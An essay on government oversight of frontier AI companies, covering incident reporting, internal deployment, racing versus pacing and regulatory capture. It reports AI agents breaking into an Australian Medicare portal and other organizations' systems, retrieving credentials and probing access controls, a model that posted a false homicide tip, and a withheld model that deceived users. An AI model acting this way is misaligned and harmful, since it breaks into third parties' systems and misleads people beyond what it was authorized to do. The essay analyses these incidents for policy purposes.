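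It is also evidence that what skilled testers can find depends on their access. These testers found the flaws because OpenAI invited them in and gave them information the public didn't have. If the company had refused, they would have had to wait for the release and test the product from outside.

The UK institute has since reported that an AI agent behaved in ways its testers had not authorized during cyber tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) did not cover that case, but the company said it planned to assess it too. The institute, a government body, saw the behavior in its own tests and published a report before Anthropic had finished studying it.

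AI itself may relieve the shortage of skilled staff. After finding that Claude had broken into outside organizations' systems, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, which are records of what its models did in tests, training and other work. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, a person working full time would need about 4,000 years to read them all and about 77 years to read the flagged ones. No regulator could hire enough people to read them all, but one with a good model and enough computing power could search them as Anthropic did.

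A government that did this would be trusting an AI system, probably one made by a company it oversees, to report misbehavior by AI systems. That is a serious weakness, though testers could measure it by planting known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the model found. A lack of information is harder to fix with AI, because a model can't read transcripts that the regulator doesn't have.

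### Models that stay inside the company

The main reason to expect governments' lack of information to get worse is internal deployment, in which a company uses a model for its own purposes. When a company releases a model, thousands of outsiders examine it at no cost to the government. Customers complain, academics run experiments, and rivals look for flaws. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5 within three days because they could use it. Outsiders can't examine a model that only the company's staff can use.

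A model that a company uses only internally can escape government review, because the US pre-release process starts only if the company plans a release. California does require summaries of the risks from internal use, but these rest on the companies' own assessments.

Field and colleagues give two different figures for how many AI researchers expect companies to keep their best research systems to themselves. In the results, 10 of the 20 who gave clear answers expected this. That is 40% of all 25 people interviewed. The figure in the abstract is higher, with 17 (68%) expecting systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use.

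The wording explains some of the difference. The abstract covers a gradual trend and systems reserved for "AI companies or governments", while the results cover what companies would do with models able to do AI research. Six of the 20 interviewees gave mixed answers, such as that it would vary by company. Adding all six to the 10 gives only 16, so the abstract must rest on a separate count. Only four clearly predicted a public release, so it is safest to conclude that many interviewees expected more secrecy and few expected full openness.

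According to a footnote, interviewees generally used "internal" to mean that companies would withhold a model from the public or from customers, not necessarily from government agencies. A few officials could therefore be the only people outside the company who know about a model. This would help a government that had skilled staff and an agreement with the company, but not the governments of other countries where the model might do damage.

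The interviewees gave reasons for expecting secrecy and for expecting release:

| Reason to keep a model internal | Transcripts | Reason to release it | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive advantage | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Scarce computing power | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Fear that others will copy or misuse it | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
| | | Value of outside uses | 4 |
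| | | Secrets leak anyway | 3 |

The argument from competitive advantage is that a model that speeds up AI research would also speed up a rival's research if the rival could buy it. A company also can't use the same chips to serve customers and run its own research at the same time. A former researcher at a frontier AI company thought that $100,000 worth of computing could do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. If he was right, the company would have to charge customers ten times what the computing cost to match the benefit of using the model itself.

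A startup founder thought that people overestimate how likely AI companies are to keep good models secret. He argued that the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and that investors want to see growing revenue. A company that holds back a good model loses revenue when a competitor is selling one. A researcher at a frontier AI company added that AI companies know little about most other industries, so they gain more by selling AI to a drug company than by trying to discover drugs themselves.

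Companies' need for revenue is a strong reason to expect them to keep selling AI, but a much weaker reason to expect them to sell their best AI. A company can keep its largest model to itself and sell distilled versions that are useful enough to customers to bring in revenue. Outsiders then see a weaker system than the one the company uses for its research.

Safety gives companies another reason not to release a model. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it tended to deceive users on purpose. Most people would want a company to make that choice. But a government that encourages it should expect more dangerous models to exist only inside companies, and will need another way to learn about them.

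### The Medicare portal

The breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 is a good test of whether governments have the information they need, because documents later presented to parliament show who knew about it and when. OpenAI had asked an experimental AI agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the agent ran on an internal model that was not meant for release and lacked the full safeguards of its public products.

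The agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records. Most of the dates below, in Australian time, come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
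| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff see the email |
| September 15 | They confirm that the flaw is real |
| September 19 | By about this date, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute know |
| September 23 | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |

The news reached the prime minister's office three months after the break-in. For the first 54 days, nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the breach. The company found it only because an earlier incident, in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, led it to review billions of past training and test runs. OpenAI then investigated for 29 days before sending the email, and the news took another nine days to pass through the Australian government.

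Only the 29-day delay fits the usual picture of a company that knows something the government doesn't. OpenAI explained that it had needed time to investigate because it wanted to give a full account. That was reasonable, but the flaw was still in the portal during that month, and anyone else could have found it. The account was also unreliable. The September 10 email reported "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials," but the company's later statement listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. An early warning marked as provisional would have been more useful than this late and inaccurate one. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

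The nine days the government took had more to do with organization than with skill. OpenAI had emailed the agency's inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and a weekend passed before they began to check the claim. They then confirmed the flaw within about a day, so the agency had people who could understand the problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a report on a website that tracks AI incidents, the agency first contacted OpenAI for details only on September 22, although the email had offered a briefing.

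OpenAI had no clear duty to notify Australia. Australia's existing data-breach scheme covers personal information and puts the duty on the organization that held it, so it did not clearly apply to an AI company whose agent had taken other kinds of files. If California's law required a report, that report would have gone to a state office, not to Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic later acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

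A duty to report would have helped, but only partly. If Australia had required a report within 15 days of discovery, as California does for the incidents its law covers, the email would have been due by about August 27, two weeks before it came. A 72-hour limit would have brought it forward by 26 days. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, which were more than half of the total delay.

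### The Philadelphia tip

On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases, though it had none.

Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about this on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip and two days before Anthropic published its report. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable." The dates don't show how long Anthropic was unaware of the tip and how long it spent investigating.

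Unlike the Australian government, the police had the evidence all along. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that when the police looked, they found the submission in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. But they had no way of knowing that an AI company's test had produced it, and a larger police budget for AI experts would not have changed that.

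The harm was very small, because an ordinary spam filter caught the tip. Without the filter, a detective might have spent days on it, or called a victim's family with false hope. The case matters more as an example of what the rules miss. California's law is very unlikely to cover one false tip that nobody read, and New York's law was not yet in force. Rules aimed at secret frontier models would also have missed the case, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model that anyone could already use, although outsiders couldn't see how Anthropic was using it.

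Anthropic informed more of the government than it had to. It notified each agency involved and briefed the White House on the cases that affected federal, state and local bodies. But it chose whom to tell and when. A less open company, or one more afraid of bad publicity, could have deleted the transcript and left the tip in the spam folder.

### What the companies found and published

Almost everything the public knows about these two cases began with OpenAI and Anthropic searching their own old records. Services Australia hadn't noticed the break-in, and the police hadn't noticed the tip. Without those searches, both incidents would probably still be unknown. The searches count in the companies' favor and make it hard to describe the cases simply as secretive companies deceiving governments.

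Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity evaluations soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. Nine days later, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, and it urged other AI companies to carry out similar reviews. No law required Anthropic to conduct the review or publish the results.

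However, the search was incomplete, covering only about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cyber test. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff discovered a set they had missed, which contained a fourth break-in from January. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. The company widened its search to the 481 million transcripts only after this discovery, and found no further cases as serious as those four.

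A well-intentioned internal review had missed the January incident. Anthropic found it because it had to put its records in order for METR's request. Regular outside access might therefore be valuable even if the outsiders never spotted anything themselves.

Companies also decide how much detail to give. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the October report that included the police tip, omits the names of the organizations involved, both at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but outsiders must still rely on Anthropic's judgment that the cases had "minimal real-world impact." A government agency could see the names in confidence and check that judgment.

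OpenAI's record is more mixed. According to Smalley and Greig, the company did not confirm that its agents were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face until five days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI has since limited live internet access during this kind of research, and believes its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare breach and alerted staff immediately. If so, the year's most useful reform may have been a technical one inside the company, because it addresses the 54 days that no reporting deadline could have shortened.

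A company that voluntarily searches 481 million transcripts and publishes what it finds will look more dangerous than one that never searches. Newspapers will report its incidents, legislators will question its executives, and customers may leave. Two companies disclosed anyway, which is encouraging, but it would be unwise to assume that all companies will, or that these two will disclose an incident more serious than a misfiled tip.

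### What a reporting rule would need to cover

Australia intends to make incident reporting a legal duty instead of leaving it to companies' discretion. Albanese announced on November 10 that companies would have to report misaligned behavior and cyber incidents, and that a new regulator could impose "significant penalties." The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027. It accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) points out that the recommendation on reporting was only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting." The announcement went further than the recommendation, and the bill could follow either.

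The two cases suggest three requirements for such a law. Its duties would have to begin when an incident occurs, not when a model is released, because the Medicare agent was never meant for release. They would have to cover ordinary models as well as frontier ones, or they would not apply to the Philadelphia tip. The deadline would have to be early, so the company would first send a short provisional warning that it could correct later.

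Rules for reporting near misses are harder to write. OpenAI's agents also tried to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and failed. The company judged that this case did not meet its own criterion for disclosure because the information the agents obtained seemed to be public. A regulator might still want to know about the failed attempts. Aviation authorities collect reports of near collisions because these are much more common than crashes and have many of the same causes. But AI agents probably make many small attempts of this kind, and a law requiring a report of each one could make the few important ones hard to find. Someone with technical skill would have to decide which attempts companies must report and then read the reports.

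Reporting deadlines don't help with incidents that a company hasn't noticed, and if the law requires only reporting, the easiest way to comply is to look less carefully. A law could also require companies to keep records of what their agents do on the internet and search them regularly, as banks must monitor transactions for signs of money laundering. This would burden companies more than reporting alone, and they would have reasonable worries about the cost and about the privacy of anyone whose data appeared in the records.

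If a reporting law sent every warning to an inbox that staff checked once a day, it would repeat September's delay. The government agency receiving the warnings therefore needs a contact who is always on duty and the authority to alert other agencies the same day. It also needs arrangements with foreign governments. OpenAI's agent was run by an American company and broke into an Australian system, and a confidential report to the US government would not have fixed the portal.

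## Why competition weakens restraint

An official with legal power, good engineers and a full incident report may still decide not to act. If she slows her country's AI companies while foreign ones carry on, her country may lose its lead without anyone becoming safer. A chief executive faces the same problem with rival companies. Institutions could therefore fail to restrain AI even if they were quick and well informed.

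### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* described this problem in July 2026, saying that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It didn't list the technical and governance tools it said the world lacked. These might include a way to check what a rival's data center is computing and a treaty that settles what happens when a check finds a violation.

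They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools, because society "may need the option to buy time." They did not ask for a slowdown. Someone who opposes slowing down today could sign in good conscience, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many employees want to slow down now.

The number of signatories grew quickly at first. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 as of July 28. An early copy of *Pacing the Frontier* lists 1,171 names and a later one lists 1,386, about 22% more than on July 28. The later copy shows two prominent names that the early one did not show: Ilya Sutskever, who runs the startup Safe Superintelligence, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed, as did Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic. Several signatories therefore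 run the research that they want to be able to slow, but they can't make their rivals slow down too.

The signatories gave different reasons for signing in their personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wanted to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate, and hoped they would start designing ways to do it before the government got involved. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that international competition would shrink the margin for error. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, a foreign national, thought the liberties of the free world depended on an effort with US support. Edward Hughes, chief scientist of Inherent, wanted time to understand how AI would change society.

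Sutskever gave his support but wrote that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse." He gave no example, but one would be an agreement that binds only the companies that were already careful. The careless ones would then gain on them, and the most capable systems would end up with the developers least likely to handle them well.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

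On September 12, Amodei (2026) turned the employees' general request into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had been convinced by AI's growing role in building its successors and by the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

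By "pacing" he did not mean a halt to training. He meant that companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators would confirm it. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
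2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with serious attention to checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and that step doesn't require it to slow down. Amodei noted that some forms of the second would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements among rivals to hold back their products. So even if every American company wanted to slow down, they might need the government's permission to do it together.

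Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call, but President Trump did not. He told reporters the next day that the US was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins," according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, accepted the need for some guardrails but called losing the edge over China a national security threat. This reply depends on China continuing to race while the US slowed down, but the last step of Amodei's plan was for both countries to slow.

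Other officials answered that worried companies were free to stop. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the same point on Fox News, according to *白宫反问AI公司* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This is hard to reconcile with Trump's answer, because if a country that slows alone loses the race, so does a company. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promises to pause unilaterally.

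Sacks also suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would protect Anthropic from newer rivals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubted that he should set the pace, since his company was winning. Their suspicion is reasonable because the leading company benefits from a rule that freezes everyone's position, though a rule that benefits the leader can also be a good idea.

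Amodei warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition," and that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook." Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the US was restricting China's computing power.

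### When racing is the better choice

A simple model from game theory shows why developers might race even if all of them would prefer not to. Two developers, A and B, each choose to pace or to race. The invented numbers show how good each outcome is for them:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Suppose two competitors, A and B, each choose between pacing and racing, and score points for the outcome. If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. They both race and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

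Better information won't help, because neither developer has made a mistake. Promises won't help either, because if A believes B's promise to pace, A can get a payoff of 4 instead of 3 by breaking its own promise.

A penalty can make pacing the better choice. Suppose an inspector catches a racing developer with probability *q* and the developer then loses *p*. This lowers the average payoff from racing by *qp*. Against a rival that paces, racing yields 4 − *qp* and pacing yields 3. Against a rival that races, racing yields 1 − *qp* and pacing yields 0. In both cases, pacing is better when *qp* is greater than 1.

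| Chance of catching a racer | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 10 |

With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty must be greater than 4, the full amount the developer could win by racing alone. When inspection is weak, penalties must be very harsh to deter racing, but a company can't pay a fine larger than it is worth. Deterrence is weaker still when models can cheat on tests and regulators can't see internal deployment, because both lower the chance of detection.

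Companies already face one penalty of this kind because, as Sacks pointed out, they risk enormous liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. But a court can make a company pay only after the damage, and only if the victims can trace the attack to the company's model. If frontier companies are still racing, they presumably expect to lose less from liability than from falling behind.

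### When trust can be enough

If a developer who races alone gets 2 instead of 4, A's best choice depends on what A expects B to do. A does better by pacing if B paces (3 rather than 2) and by racing if B races (1 rather than 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

Let *t* be the probability A assigns to B pacing. Pacing gives A an average of 3*t*, and racing gives 2*t* + (1 − *t*), or 1 + *t*, so pacing is better if *t* is more than one half. If both developers are fairly confident in each other, they can both pace without any penalty. If they aren't, both may race for years even though they want to stop.

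Even a small penalty helps here. If the penalty for racing averages 0.5, A needs only 25% confidence in B instead of 50%. The same penalty would change nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because it is less than 1.

The lone racer's payoff depends largely on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose winning is worth 4, losing control of the winning system is worth −4, and the chance of losing control is *r*. The lone racer then gets 4 − 8*r* on average. That falls below the 3 from pacing together once *r* is above 12.5%, and reaches 2 when *r* is 25%. Pacing alone would still be unattractive, because a developer that did so would give up the race and still be hit by any catastrophe the other caused.

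Officials and researchers misunderstand each other partly because they expect different outcomes for the winner of the AI race. Trump has said that the winner "wins," which treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma with a large prize, and that robots will not take over the world. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, which nobody wins. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the belief, common among US policymakers, that whoever first builds human-level AI will gain a decisive advantage. Much of the disagreement about whether China would cooperate may come from disagreement about what happens to the winner.

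Researchers also see the situation differently from one another. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, hoped that Chinese developers would see the same danger and said that it "should be easy to cooperate" on slowing down. That is the optimistic version of the stag hunt. Schulman's wish for common knowledge also makes most sense in a stag hunt, because each side's choice depends on what it believes about the other. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI described something closer to the prisoner's dilemma when he wrote that individual companies and countries have an interest "by default" in pushing ahead. Gao's remark that nobody will stop unilaterally fits both games, because a side that stops alone gets 0 in either.

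In a prisoner's dilemma, institutions need inspectors and the power to impose a loss larger than the gain from cheating. In a stag hunt, they mainly need to give each side good reason to believe that the other is limiting its pace, for example by having evaluators examine both companies and publishing the findings. A public statement signed by rival chief scientists could also help provide that assurance.

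The two developers may also disagree about the danger. If A thinks racing alone is worth 2 but B thinks it is worth 4, B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, A will race too. One developer that considers only the gains from winning is enough to keep both racing, so researchers who want a slowdown have to convince their rivals and governments as well as each other.

### Checking an agreement between countries

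Countries have no government above them to fine a cheater, so the main penalty is often that the other side starts racing again. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer that secretly races for one round gains 1. If its rival finds out and both race for the next round, the cheater gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. That deters cheating only if the chance of detection is above 50%. If both sides would race for five rounds, the loss is 10, and the chance of detection only has to be above 10%. But automated AI research could undermine this threat, because a country that gains a decisive lead by cheating once may not care what its rival does next.

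One of the strictest proposed agreements comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI. Under their proposal, a coalition led by the US and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while people kept access to current, safe AI applications. Verification is central because the countries don't trust each other.

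Some limits on AI development would be easier to check than others. Large data centers use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, so inspectors could probably count most of the chips in them. It is harder to tell what the chips are being used for, because the same chips can run a model for customers one day and train a new one the next. Research is even harder to monitor, since a scientist can work out a better training method on a whiteboard. As better software reduces the computing power needed for a given capability, inspectors would also have to watch smaller and smaller data centers.

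More modest proposals would prepare governments for an agreement but let them decide later whether to slow AI development. The think tank IFP recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify compliance. It also wants national AI institutes to build the technical skills needed for this work. These recommendations are close to what the employees asked for.

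A country also has to want to join. Suppose that China expects a payoff of only 0.5 from an agreement that leaves it permanently behind, and 1 if both countries race. No penalty for cheating will persuade it to sign, because the penalty applies only to members. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that the calls for a slowdown came across in China as an attempt to preserve the American lead. An agreement might therefore have to offer China something, such as the access to chips that Amodei wants to withhold.

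The US and China have taken a smaller step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomed the White House's move in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Kratsios had said before Xi's visit that the two countries could talk productively about avoiding shared risks. A hotline doesn't limit anyone's research, but it could give the two governments practice exchanging information that each has reasons to hide.

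### The Paris Call and the UN deadline

On November 9, President Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories that day were:

- **Countries:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.

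Four civil society groups also signed the declaration, which stayed open to more signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list but omits Sakana AI.

The most important countries that did not sign the Paris Call were the US and China, although *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta did not sign either, and xAI is not on the lists, so only two of the five frontier AI companies that Field and colleagues named had joined.

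Developers who signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting a model down during training, after release, and during internal use, which many rules don't cover. They promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk," which leaves them plenty of room to decline. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for sharing reports of serious incidents "would help."

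The declaration sets no deadlines, no common limits on risk and no penalties. In the model's terms, *p* is zero, so the declaration would not stop a developer in a prisoner's dilemma from racing. It could help in a stag hunt if the signatories publish comparable test results, as they agreed to do, because each would then know more about the others. Even the commitment to verification was unsettled. The Dutch government's version and the one in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list it among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

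Two weeks later, on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year is very short for a global negotiation, but AI can change a great deal in that time. Guterres also has no power to make any country accept a framework.

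The UN has the advantage of including almost every country. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that an agreement among democracies cannot manage risks on the scale that Amodei describes. It proposes a General Assembly process on verification before the next major leap in AI capability, with a central role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks. It also calls for a body with broad legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This would address the complaint that a few rich countries write the rules, but it wouldn't by itself solve the problem of rivalry between the United States and China, because a majority vote in the General Assembly would not get inspectors into either country's data centers.

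### Keeping the lead

The main argument against slowing down is that a rival could take the lead and might use it badly. Some people who want to pace AI partly agree. In a paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies should secure a commanding lead by tightening controls on chips and preventing Chinese companies from copying American models. In November, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

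Some safety rules would shrink a lead more than others. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that outside safety audits and checks on the location of chips would add perhaps another 1% to the burden on companies. It also points out that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one. These points are a good answer to the claim that any safety rule would lose the race. They don't settle whether a speed limit would, such as the one Amodei now proposes on AI self-improvement, because a speed limit is meant to slow development.

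A country that is six months ahead in AI could spend three of those months on safety and still be in front. Chip controls are meant to support pacing by lengthening the lead, which leaves more time for caution. But that time runs out, and the controls make the rival less willing to join an agreement that would last longer. Amodei wants both the controls and an agreement, but he has not shown how to get China's cooperation while trying to hold China back.

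### Past treaties and future crises

Rivals have agreed to limit dangerous technology before, even during the Cold War. In a 1987 treaty, the US and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and to let each other's inspectors watch. They had destroyed nearly 2,700 by 1991. The treaty ended in 2019 after the US accused Russia of violating it, but it had lasted for decades between governments that deeply distrusted each other.

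The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a huge biological weapons program. Frontier AI currently needs large, expensive facilities that inspectors can find, as missiles do. But as in biology, the same laboratory can do both harmless and dangerous work, and AI will become more like biology if capable models need less and less computing power.

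The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave countries reasons to join. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and later helped poorer members pay for substitutes. An AI agreement could copy this by giving only members access to advanced chips. However, companies had or could develop good substitutes for the banned chemicals, and there is no obvious substitute for the most capable AI. An expert interviewed for CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

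Those treaties also followed a crisis. The US and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962, then agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. Many policy experts likewise expect an accident to force change in AI. The Hugging Face break-in, a smaller incident, has already had some effect. Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. In the model, a frightening accident could lower everyone's estimate of what a lone racer wins and turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

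Waiting for a crisis is still a bad plan. The damage might be permanent, or governments might respond with the kind of hasty rule Sutskever warned about. A crisis could also increase distrust between governments. If an American company's agents shut down hospitals in Shanghai, Beijing might not believe that the agents had acted without orders. An incident hotline would let Washington explain quickly, but only if the company had noticed what its agents were doing, and OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare breach.

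## Whether overseers are independent of the companies

Governments rely on AI companies to notice what their AI agents have done, and often to explain what it means. A government agency that depends on companies in this way could act quickly and competently and still serve them instead of the public. More engineers and faster procedures wouldn't solve this problem, because it concerns the agency's goals.

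### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, for example because a licensing rule keeps new competitors out. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), under which an industry has captured its regulator when the rules repeatedly favor the industry over the public interest because of the industry's own efforts. By this test, one bad decision isn't capture, and neither is a lax rule that officials wrote out of ignorance, even if companies like it.

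Suppose an agency must decide how soon a company has to report that its AI agent has broken into someone's computers. Several things could happen, and only the last is capture:

- **Consultation:** The agency asks companies, hospitals and security experts how long an investigation takes, and publishes their answers.
- **Dependence on industry knowledge:** Only the companies know how long it takes to search their records, so the agency has to use their estimate.
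- **Lobbying:** A company pays people to argue for 30 days instead of three.
- **Capture:** The agency chooses 30 days although its own evidence favors three, and makes similar choices year after year because officials want to please the companies or hope to work for them.

Overseers who depend on companies can be captured by them without anyone behaving corruptly. The legal scholar James Kwak described "cultural capture," in which officials adopt the outlook of people they admire and meet often. Officials influenced in this way would probably think of themselves as well informed.

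The definition also requires a view of what the public interest is, and people disagree about that. Almost all the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed thought it important for regulators to consider how AI affects different groups, but a rule can help one group and hurt another. Some accusations of capture are therefore ordinary disagreements about policy.

### When the company has the best proposal

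OpenAI and Anthropic have both published plans for regulating companies like themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a model's deployment, while Anthropic's plan, published eight days later and modeled on aviation regulation, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests.

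A new regulator might read both plans, along with proposals from universities and consumer groups, and adopt Anthropic's almost word for word because no other proposal has a workable way to stop a dangerous release. This wouldn't be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because the rule would serve the public and the regulator would have chosen it for that reason. Rejecting the best proposal because a company wrote it wouldn't show that the regulator was independent.

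Outsiders can't see the regulator's reasons. Expensive tests might also suit Anthropic, which can afford them more easily than a startup can. It would help if the regulator published the alternatives it had considered and explained its choice, but its later behavior would be better evidence. The regulator is probably captured if it changes the rule only when Anthropic asks, but probably not if it tightens the rule a year later over Anthropic's objections.

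The US government has made this kind of check difficult. In August 2026 it discussed its testing framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. It kept the framework private, and smaller AI companies objected, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The framework may be sensible, but small companies can't tell whether it favors large ones without seeing it. Still, the government doesn't simply do what the leading companies want, since it forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models in June.

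### Influence over research and elections

Most researchers in the 2024 survey thought industry had too much say over research priorities, and one respondent's greatest worry about AI was that the "leading edge of research is not in universities." This affects oversight because regulators look to researchers for independent advice. If companies decide which problems researchers study, a regulator may find many experts on making models more useful but few on checking companies' claims about them.

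However, the survey question was about research, so the answers don't show that most researchers think regulators are captured. The two-thirds support for holding AI's creators responsible is also hard to reconcile with the idea that AI researchers generally want to be left alone.

Most respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source, though O'Donovan and colleagues didn't define the term. Outsiders who download a model can examine it without the company's permission, so they don't have to stay on good terms with the company. But nobody can recall a downloaded model if they find something dangerous in it.

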